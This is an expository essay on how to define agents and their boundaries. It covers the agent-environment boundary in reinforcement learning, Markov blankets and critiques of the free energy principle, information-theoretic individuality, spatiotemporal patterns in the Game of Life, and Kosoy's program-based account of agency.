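Programs that learn to play video games often shrink each screen image before processing it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program will behave the same either way. But the choice changes what counts as an observation, and so it changes the *optimal value function*, which gives the highest total reward a player can expect after each observation and action. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that the choice also changes which guarantees reinforcement learning theory can provide about a program.

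Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely screens and one button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B. The program can't tell the screens apart, so it predicts a reward of 0.5 for both. If this blurring counts as part of the environment, there is only one observation, and 0.5 is exactly the right prediction. A standard theorem then guarantees the program an average reward of 0.5. If the blurring counts as part of the program, the right predictions are 1 and 0, so the program's mean squared error is 0.25. The guarantee then falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is below 0.

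Jiang addresses this by restating the theory so that it mentions observations only through the program's predictions about its data. Those predictions are the same wherever we draw the boundary. This works for guarantees about learning, but many tests of agency compare a system with the best that anything in its position could do, and that comparison still depends on the boundary.

Suppose the left of two buttons pays 1 on screen A and the right one pays 1 on screen B. A player who can't tell the screens apart earns 0.5 on average, whatever it presses. If we count whatever blurs the screens as part of the environment, no player could do better, so this one is optimal. If we count it as part of the player, the best policy earns 1, and this player does no better than chance. The mouse with the poor sense of smell scored either 0.02 or 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the same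 reason.

### Markov blankets

When nobody has marked an agent's boundary, we might look for it in the statistical relationships between variables. Suppose a thermostat has been disconnected from the boiler, and its switch depends only on the present sensor reading, apart from occasional faults. The switch's position is evidence about whether the room is cold, but it adds nothing once we know the reading. The reading is therefore a *Markov blanket* between the switch and the room, a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside.

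The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to his *free energy principle*. In a 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*, he divided the blanket into sensory variables, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables, through which the inside affects the outside. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a system that fluctuates at random but settles down, so that each combination of its values has a fixed long-run probability.
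2. Suppose that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the blanket.
3. Then we can pair each internal state with a set of probabilities for the outside, and read these as the system's beliefs.
4. The internal and active variables will tend to change in ways that reduce a quantity called *free energy*.
5. The inside therefore appears to infer what is going on outside and to act accordingly.

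Free energy is the sum of two terms:

F = −ln p(blanket and internal state) + D(belief, actual probabilities).

The first term is high when the system is in a state that is rare for it. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the belief is from the long-run probabilities of the outside, given the blanket and the internal state, and is zero only if the two are the same. If the argument were right, finding a blanket would give us both a boundary and a set of beliefs.

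Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that several steps fail. One problem is that papers on the principle use at least two definitions of a blanket. One definition requires that the inside and outside never influence each other directly, while the other requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket's present values. Biehl and colleagues gave counterexamples showing that neither condition implies the other.

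A thermostat with a memory shows that the absence of direct influence does not guarantee statistical independence. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and has a 0.9 probability of staying the same from one hour to the next. The sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, and the thermostat stores the previous hour's reading. The room can affect the memory only through the sensor, so it has no direct influence on it. But when the sensor now reads "cold", the probability that the room is cold is 92 per cent if the stored reading is also "cold", and only 58 per cent if the stored reading is "warm". The memory provides information about the room that the present reading doesn't, so the room and the memory are not independent given the present reading. This makes it awkward to use the statistical definition to find believers, because we would expect a believer to have a useful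 memory.

Biehl and colleagues also proved by counterexample that the central lemma, which says that a suitable free energy always exists, is false as stated. Their proof assumes that the belief depends only on the internal state. If the belief can also depend on the blanket, the lemma becomes true but trivial, because we can define the belief to be the actual probabilities.

Even when the lemma holds, it shows only that D has no slope in certain directions, but Friston's argument needs D to be zero. Suppose an internal state always stands for 90 per cent confidence that the room is cold, while the true figure is always 60 per cent. D is then about 0.23 nats everywhere, so it has no slope even though the belief is wrong.

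Some later papers added assumptions that make the equations easier to handle. Biehl and colleagues showed that under one combination of these assumptions, the sensory variables can't directly affect the inside and the active variables can't directly affect the outside, so it is hard to see why they should be called sensory and active. Biehl and colleagues left open whether these problems can be fixed, and stressed that their objections don't apply to models that *assume* an agent minimises free energy.

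Friston and two colleagues replied in 2021 with *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They discussed which parts of a system may drive one another in a cycle, and distinguished exact inference from approximate inference, in which a belief need only be close to the true probabilities. The distinction is a reasonable answer to the demand that D be zero, but a boundary alone no longer guarantees the result.

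A similar exchange concerned linear systems, where the mathematics is simplest. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) pointed out an ambiguity in the theory's account of how a system's most probable state moves. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) welcomed the criticism and traced the ambiguity to earlier papers. But they argued that the critics had misinterpreted how free energy relates to surprise, especially where each is lowest.

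Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Judea Pearl had introduced the term for a feature of statistical models, a set of variables that, once known, allows a modeller to ignore others. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that Friston's followers had come to treat blankets as real boundaries in nature, like skin or a cell membrane, without defending the move. If we add a variable to our model of the thermostat, such as a draught that chills both the room and the switch, the reading alone is no longer a blanket, although the thermostat has not changed. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston answered such criticism in 2022 by saying that the free energy principle is openly a way of modelling things that look as if they model their surroundings. That answer is consistent, but it gives up the hope of identifying agents' boundaries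 directly from the physics.

Having a Markov blanket also doesn't give a system goals in any demanding sense. On Friston's account, the states a system usually occupies serve as its preferences because they make the first term of free energy low. By that standard, a stone at the bottom of a valley prefers to be there, much as Dennett's lectern could be said to want to stay where it is.

### Individuals that carry information forward

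A human body contains about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, and biologists disagree about whether the microbes are part of the individual. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) wanted a method for settling such questions that didn't rely on membranes or genes and would also work on unfamiliar life on another planet. They proposed that an individual is a collection of processes that carries information about itself from the past into the future.

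They measured this with *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. Let S be the system and E its environment now, and let S′ be the system one step later. They defined three quantities:

- *Organismal individuality* is I(S′; S), how much the system's present tells us about its future.
- *Colonial individuality* is I(S′; S | E), how much the system's present tells us about its future if we already know the environment.
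- *Environmental determination* is I(S′; E | S), how much the environment tells us about the system's future if we already know the system.

We can work these out for some household objects. A coin lies on a tray that someone jolts every minute, and one jolt in ten turns the coin over. A weathervane with two positions follows the wind with an hour's delay, and the wind changes one hour in ten. A lamp has a pull cord that switches it on or off, and every minute someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pull the cord.

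| Object | Organismal (bits) | Colonial (bits) | Environmental (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on a tray | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Weathervane | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The weathervane has the same organismal score as the coin, although all its regularity comes from the wind. The colonial measure corrects for this. The lamp is a perfect colonial individual because its next state depends on both its present state and the cord. Krakauer and colleagues found the same pattern in their own two-part example. As the joint effect of system and environment grew stronger, organismal individuality tended to disappear and colonial individuality tended to appear.

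The lectern's score depends on what else might have happened. If it has only ever stood in one place, its position was never uncertain and it scores 0. If a caretaker might have put it in any of eight places, and it then stays there, we can predict its future position exactly from its present one, and it scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This information is about persistence and doesn't depend on what would be good for the lectern.

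Krakauer and colleagues suggested finding a boundary by starting with a few variables and adding more, checking each time whether individuality rises and environmental determination falls. Suppose three lamps start on or off at random. Two of them swap states every minute, and the third never changes.

| System | Organismal (bits) | Environmental (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One swapping lamp | 0 | 1 |
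| Both swapping lamps | 2 | 0 |
| All three lamps | 3 | 0 |

The drop in environmental determination is a good reason to group the two swapping lamps together. But organismal individuality rises again when we add the unrelated third lamp. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged that neither individuality measure ever falls as a system grows, so these measures can't locate a precise boundary unless we penalize size. They did not propose a specific penalty.

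The time step matters too. If we look at the lamps only every two minutes, each swapping lamp is always back in its original state. Each then scores 1 bit by itself, with no influence from outside, so the pair no longer looks like a unit. In an earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues conceded that their approach gave no way to identify the best variables, and that few regularities would appear over very short or very long time scales. They hoped that the search for individuals would itself show which choices were good.

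*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to populations of species. It counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything to the group makes the prediction worse. This gives a clearer rule for when to stop adding to the group, but it only works with a score that can fall as the group grows. The rule would also pick out species that merely keep one another's numbers steady, whether or not the group has a goal.

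### Following a glider

After eight ticks of Conway's Game of Life, a glider has moved diagonally and no longer occupies any of the five cells it started in. A boundary drawn around those cells would now contain nothing.

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, argued that the boundaries of living things are hard to draw for three reasons. Living things move. They also exchange matter with their surroundings, so if we followed a bacterium's original molecules, we would eventually lose track of the bacterium. And if history had gone slightly differently, the same places and molecules might have belonged to something else, or to nothing alive. Krakauer and colleagues' measures can handle the first two problems, since we can redraw the boundary at each step. But the measures average over everything that might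 happen, so they give one boundary for all possible histories, even though a glider that starts one cell lower needs a different one.

Biehl and colleagues therefore replaced sets of variables with *spatiotemporal patterns*. A pattern specifies the values of particular cells at particular times, for instance "this cell on at tick 8, and that one on at tick 9". A glider's whole flight or a bacterium's life can be a single pattern.

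Most patterns are arbitrary, so Biehl and colleagues looked for *integrated* ones, whose parts occur together more often than chance would predict. For any way of splitting a pattern into parts, the evidence of integration is

log [probability of the whole pattern / product of the probabilities of its parts].

The pattern is integrated if this evidence is positive for every possible split. Suppose one cell is on at tick 8 with probability 0.1, another is on at tick 9 with probability 0.1, and both happen with probability 0.08. The evidence is log₂(0.08 / 0.01) = 3 bits. If we add an unrelated cell that is on half the time, the probability that all three are on is 0.04. Splitting off the new cell gives log₂[0.04 / (0.08 × 0.5)] = 0, so the larger pattern is not integrated. This is an advantage over the method used for the three lamps, because the test excludes an irrelevant cell without needing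 a penalty for size.

Biehl and colleagues expected living things to be more integrated in space than rocks, because half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, while half a rock is still a rock and just as easy to find. But they also expected rocks to be well integrated over time, since a place that has a rock now will probably have one shortly afterwards. They regarded integration as a way to find persistent things of every kind, and left it to later work to identify which of those things perceive, act and have goals.

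Their experiments were very small. They ran the Game of Life on a 4 × 4 grid that wrapped round at the edges, looked at three successive ticks, and tested only the split into single cells. An empty grid scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring history scored 85.4. In a history with a moving shape, they compared all patterns that covered 14 cells at each tick, and the scores ranged from 32.5 to 54.4. The best pattern covered different cells at different ticks, as it should if it follows a moving thing. When they started the same history one cell lower, that pattern scored only 39.8 on the old cells but 54.4 again when shifted to match.

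That last result was inevitable on a grid that wraps round, so it confirms that the measure treats all places alike, but not that it has found an individual. Biehl and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive about structures relevant to agents. They had hoped to find well-known shapes, but the grid was too small to keep a shape apart from its neighbours, and they did not detect a glider. Larger grids quickly become unmanageable, since a 4 × 4 grid has 65,536 possible states and a 10 × 10 grid has about 10³⁰. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Biehl went on to study integrated patterns in small artificial systems.

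Defining what a pattern does is harder than tracking it over time, because the complete pattern already includes everything it ever did. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) proposes comparing the pattern with others that might have occurred instead. A pattern performs an action at a given time step if another pattern could have occupied the same cells, in exactly the same surroundings, and then differed at the next step. The surroundings alone would then not be enough to predict which of the two would follow. For example, a mouse acts in this sense if a mouse with a different brain state could have stood at the same junction in an identical maze and turned a different way.

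Under this definition, an atom that decays at random also acts. Biehl and Polani acknowledged that this is counterintuitive. They hoped to exclude such cases by choosing patterns more strictly or by requiring goal-directedness, but said they had no formal definition of goal-directedness.

### Two identical gliders

Measures of information have trouble telling copies apart. Two gliders of the same shape have the same contents, so we can infer everything about one from the other, although they may be far apart. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) separates them by experiment. If we change one glider and let the grid run, the change affects that glider's future and not the other's. According to the preprint, an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under the author's direction, so the theorems deserve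 independent checking.

Roughly, a later region counts as a descendant of an earlier one if it meets two conditions. First, almost any change to the earlier region must leave a trace in the later one from which we could work out what the change was. Second, a short program must be able to locate the later region, given the earlier one and its surroundings. The second condition rules out a "descendant" assembled from scattered cells that happen to hold the right information.

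The main example is a grid in which, at each tick, a cell turns on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on, and otherwise turns off. A single cell that is on becomes four after one tick. After two ticks there are still four, each two squares up, down, left or right of the start. Any picture up to 16 squares wide appears in four exact copies after 16 ticks, each 16 squares from the original. Doubrovinski describes this as one individual splitting into four.

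These individuals persist and multiply, but they do nothing to cause this, because the grid's rule copies every picture in the same way. Doubrovinski tries to identify preferred individuals with a further test, *autonomy*, which requires that changes to a region carry over fully to its descendant, while changes to the surrounding cells hardly affect the descendant. In this grid, every region of a given shape gets the same result, whether it contains a picture or is empty. Doubrovinski suggests that the test would single out particular regions only in a world with membranes that repair themselves after damage, and leaves building such a world as an open problem. A self-repairing membrane would at least look more like something with a goal, since it would return to the same state after many different disturbances.

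### Looking for programs instead of regions

Vanessa Kosoy proposes treating an agent as a program, which avoids the need to draw a boundary around it in space. She asks which programs the physical world is running and whether any of them is unusually good at maximizing a simple utility function.

Her definition of agency compares a system's policy with the policies that random programs produce, where shorter programs are more likely. For a given utility function and set of beliefs about the environment, the policy scores g bits if a random program has probability 2^(−g) of doing at least as well. The system is an agent to the extent that g exceeds the number of bits needed to state the utility function and the beliefs.

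Suppose only one random program in 2⁶⁰ gets cheese as reliably as a certain mouse, and that the mouse's goal and beliefs take 25 bits to state.

| System and attributed goal | Score g (bits) | Bits to state goal and beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, getting cheese | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Mouse, doing exactly what it does | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Mouse, avoiding cheese | about 0 | 25 | −25 |
| Lectern, staying put | 3 | 5 | −2 |

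The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A goal of doing exactly what the mouse does must contain a description of the mouse's policy, which takes about as many bits as a random program needs to produce that policy. Trivial goals that make every system optimal therefore offer no advantage. "Avoiding cheese" fails as a goal because almost any random program would avoid it better. The same reasoning rules out a perverse mouse that loves cats but always runs away from them, though it assumes that agents do well at what they want. The lectern doesn't qualify as an agent because many short programs also stay put.

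The definition needs a limit on running time. Without one, a short program that searched through every possible plan for billions of years would do as well as any mouse, and scores would have the same upper limit that Orseau and colleagues found when they let devices plan.

To find agents, Kosoy starts from a hypothesis about the physical world and asks which programs are running in it. Roughly, a program is running if the world would have to be different for its output to be different. Suppose a program takes a smell as input and outputs which way to turn at a junction, and its output for the present smell is "right". If changing that output to "left" would put a mouse in a different corridor, the world is running the program. Kosoy developed this idea within *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of reasoning about a world whose laws are only partly known. In a 2022 proposal called PreDCA,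 she suggested that an AI could use this idea to find its builders and work out what they want.

On this approach, it hardly matters whether Bohr's stick belongs to the person, because the agent is the program that guides both hand and stick. Two identical mice in identical mazes run one program in two places, so a method for finding programs can handle copies but can't be used to count the mice. The world also runs a vast number of programs that nobody would call agents, including every fragment of the mouse's program and every combination of it with the programs of nearby thermostats. Kosoy relies on the scores to distinguish agents from these other programs. Nobody can compute the scores exactly, since there is no general way to find the shortest program, and the proposal is a mathematical one rather than a working detector.

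### Searching over boundaries

Nobody appears to have published a working method that starts with unlabelled physical variables, tries different boundaries, and scores each one by how well beliefs and goals explain the behavior of what is inside. Krakauer and colleagues vary the boundary but score each one by persistence. Kenton and colleagues group decisions into agents, but only after somebody has chosen the variables. Kosoy's proposal comes closest and uses the right kind of score, but it searches through programs and can't be run as it stands.

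The most obvious obstacle is the number of candidate boundaries. There are 65,534 ways to divide a grid of 16 cells into a non-empty inside and a non-empty outside. If the boundary can change at every tick, as it must for a glider, ten ticks allow about 10⁴⁸ boundaries. For each one, we would have to work out the inside's policy, including its responses to inputs that never occurred. An inside that receives one bit per tick could face 1,024 input sequences in ten ticks. We would then have to try many utility functions and solve a planning problem for each to find out what an agent with that goal would do.

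Adding one variable at a time, as Krakauer and colleagues suggest, would reduce the 65,534 divisions of the grid to at most 136 comparisons, but it can miss groups whose members are informative only when considered all together. Biehl and colleagues recommended another shortcut, which is to find persistent patterns first and test only those for goals. This seems the most practical plan, though it could miss agents whose parts are only loosely connected, such as firms. Finding the patterns also takes a lot of computation. A pattern of 14 cells over three ticks has 42 parts, which can be split in about 3.6 × 10³⁷ ways, so Biehl and colleagues tested only one.

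Scores for different boundaries may also not be comparable, a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. The highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure grows with the number of decisions and options, so a search for the highest score would favour boundaries that enclose more of both. A search could also make a system look like a better agent by leaving out the parts that fail, and with enough freedom it could make any clumsy animal look like a perfect one. If a mouse often slips, we can exclude its paws and attribute the slips to the paws and the floor. If it misjudges smells, we can exclude its nose.

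Penalizing complicated boundaries, as Orseau and colleagues penalized complicated goals, would limit this. "Everything inside the fur" takes few bits to state, while a list of which cells belong to the mouse at each moment takes far more. Doubrovinski's requirement that a short program can locate each region works in much the same way. But "everything inside the fur except the nose" is also short, so even with the penalty we would still have to decide whether the agent includes the faulty nose or is the rest of the mouse, responding well to bad information from it.
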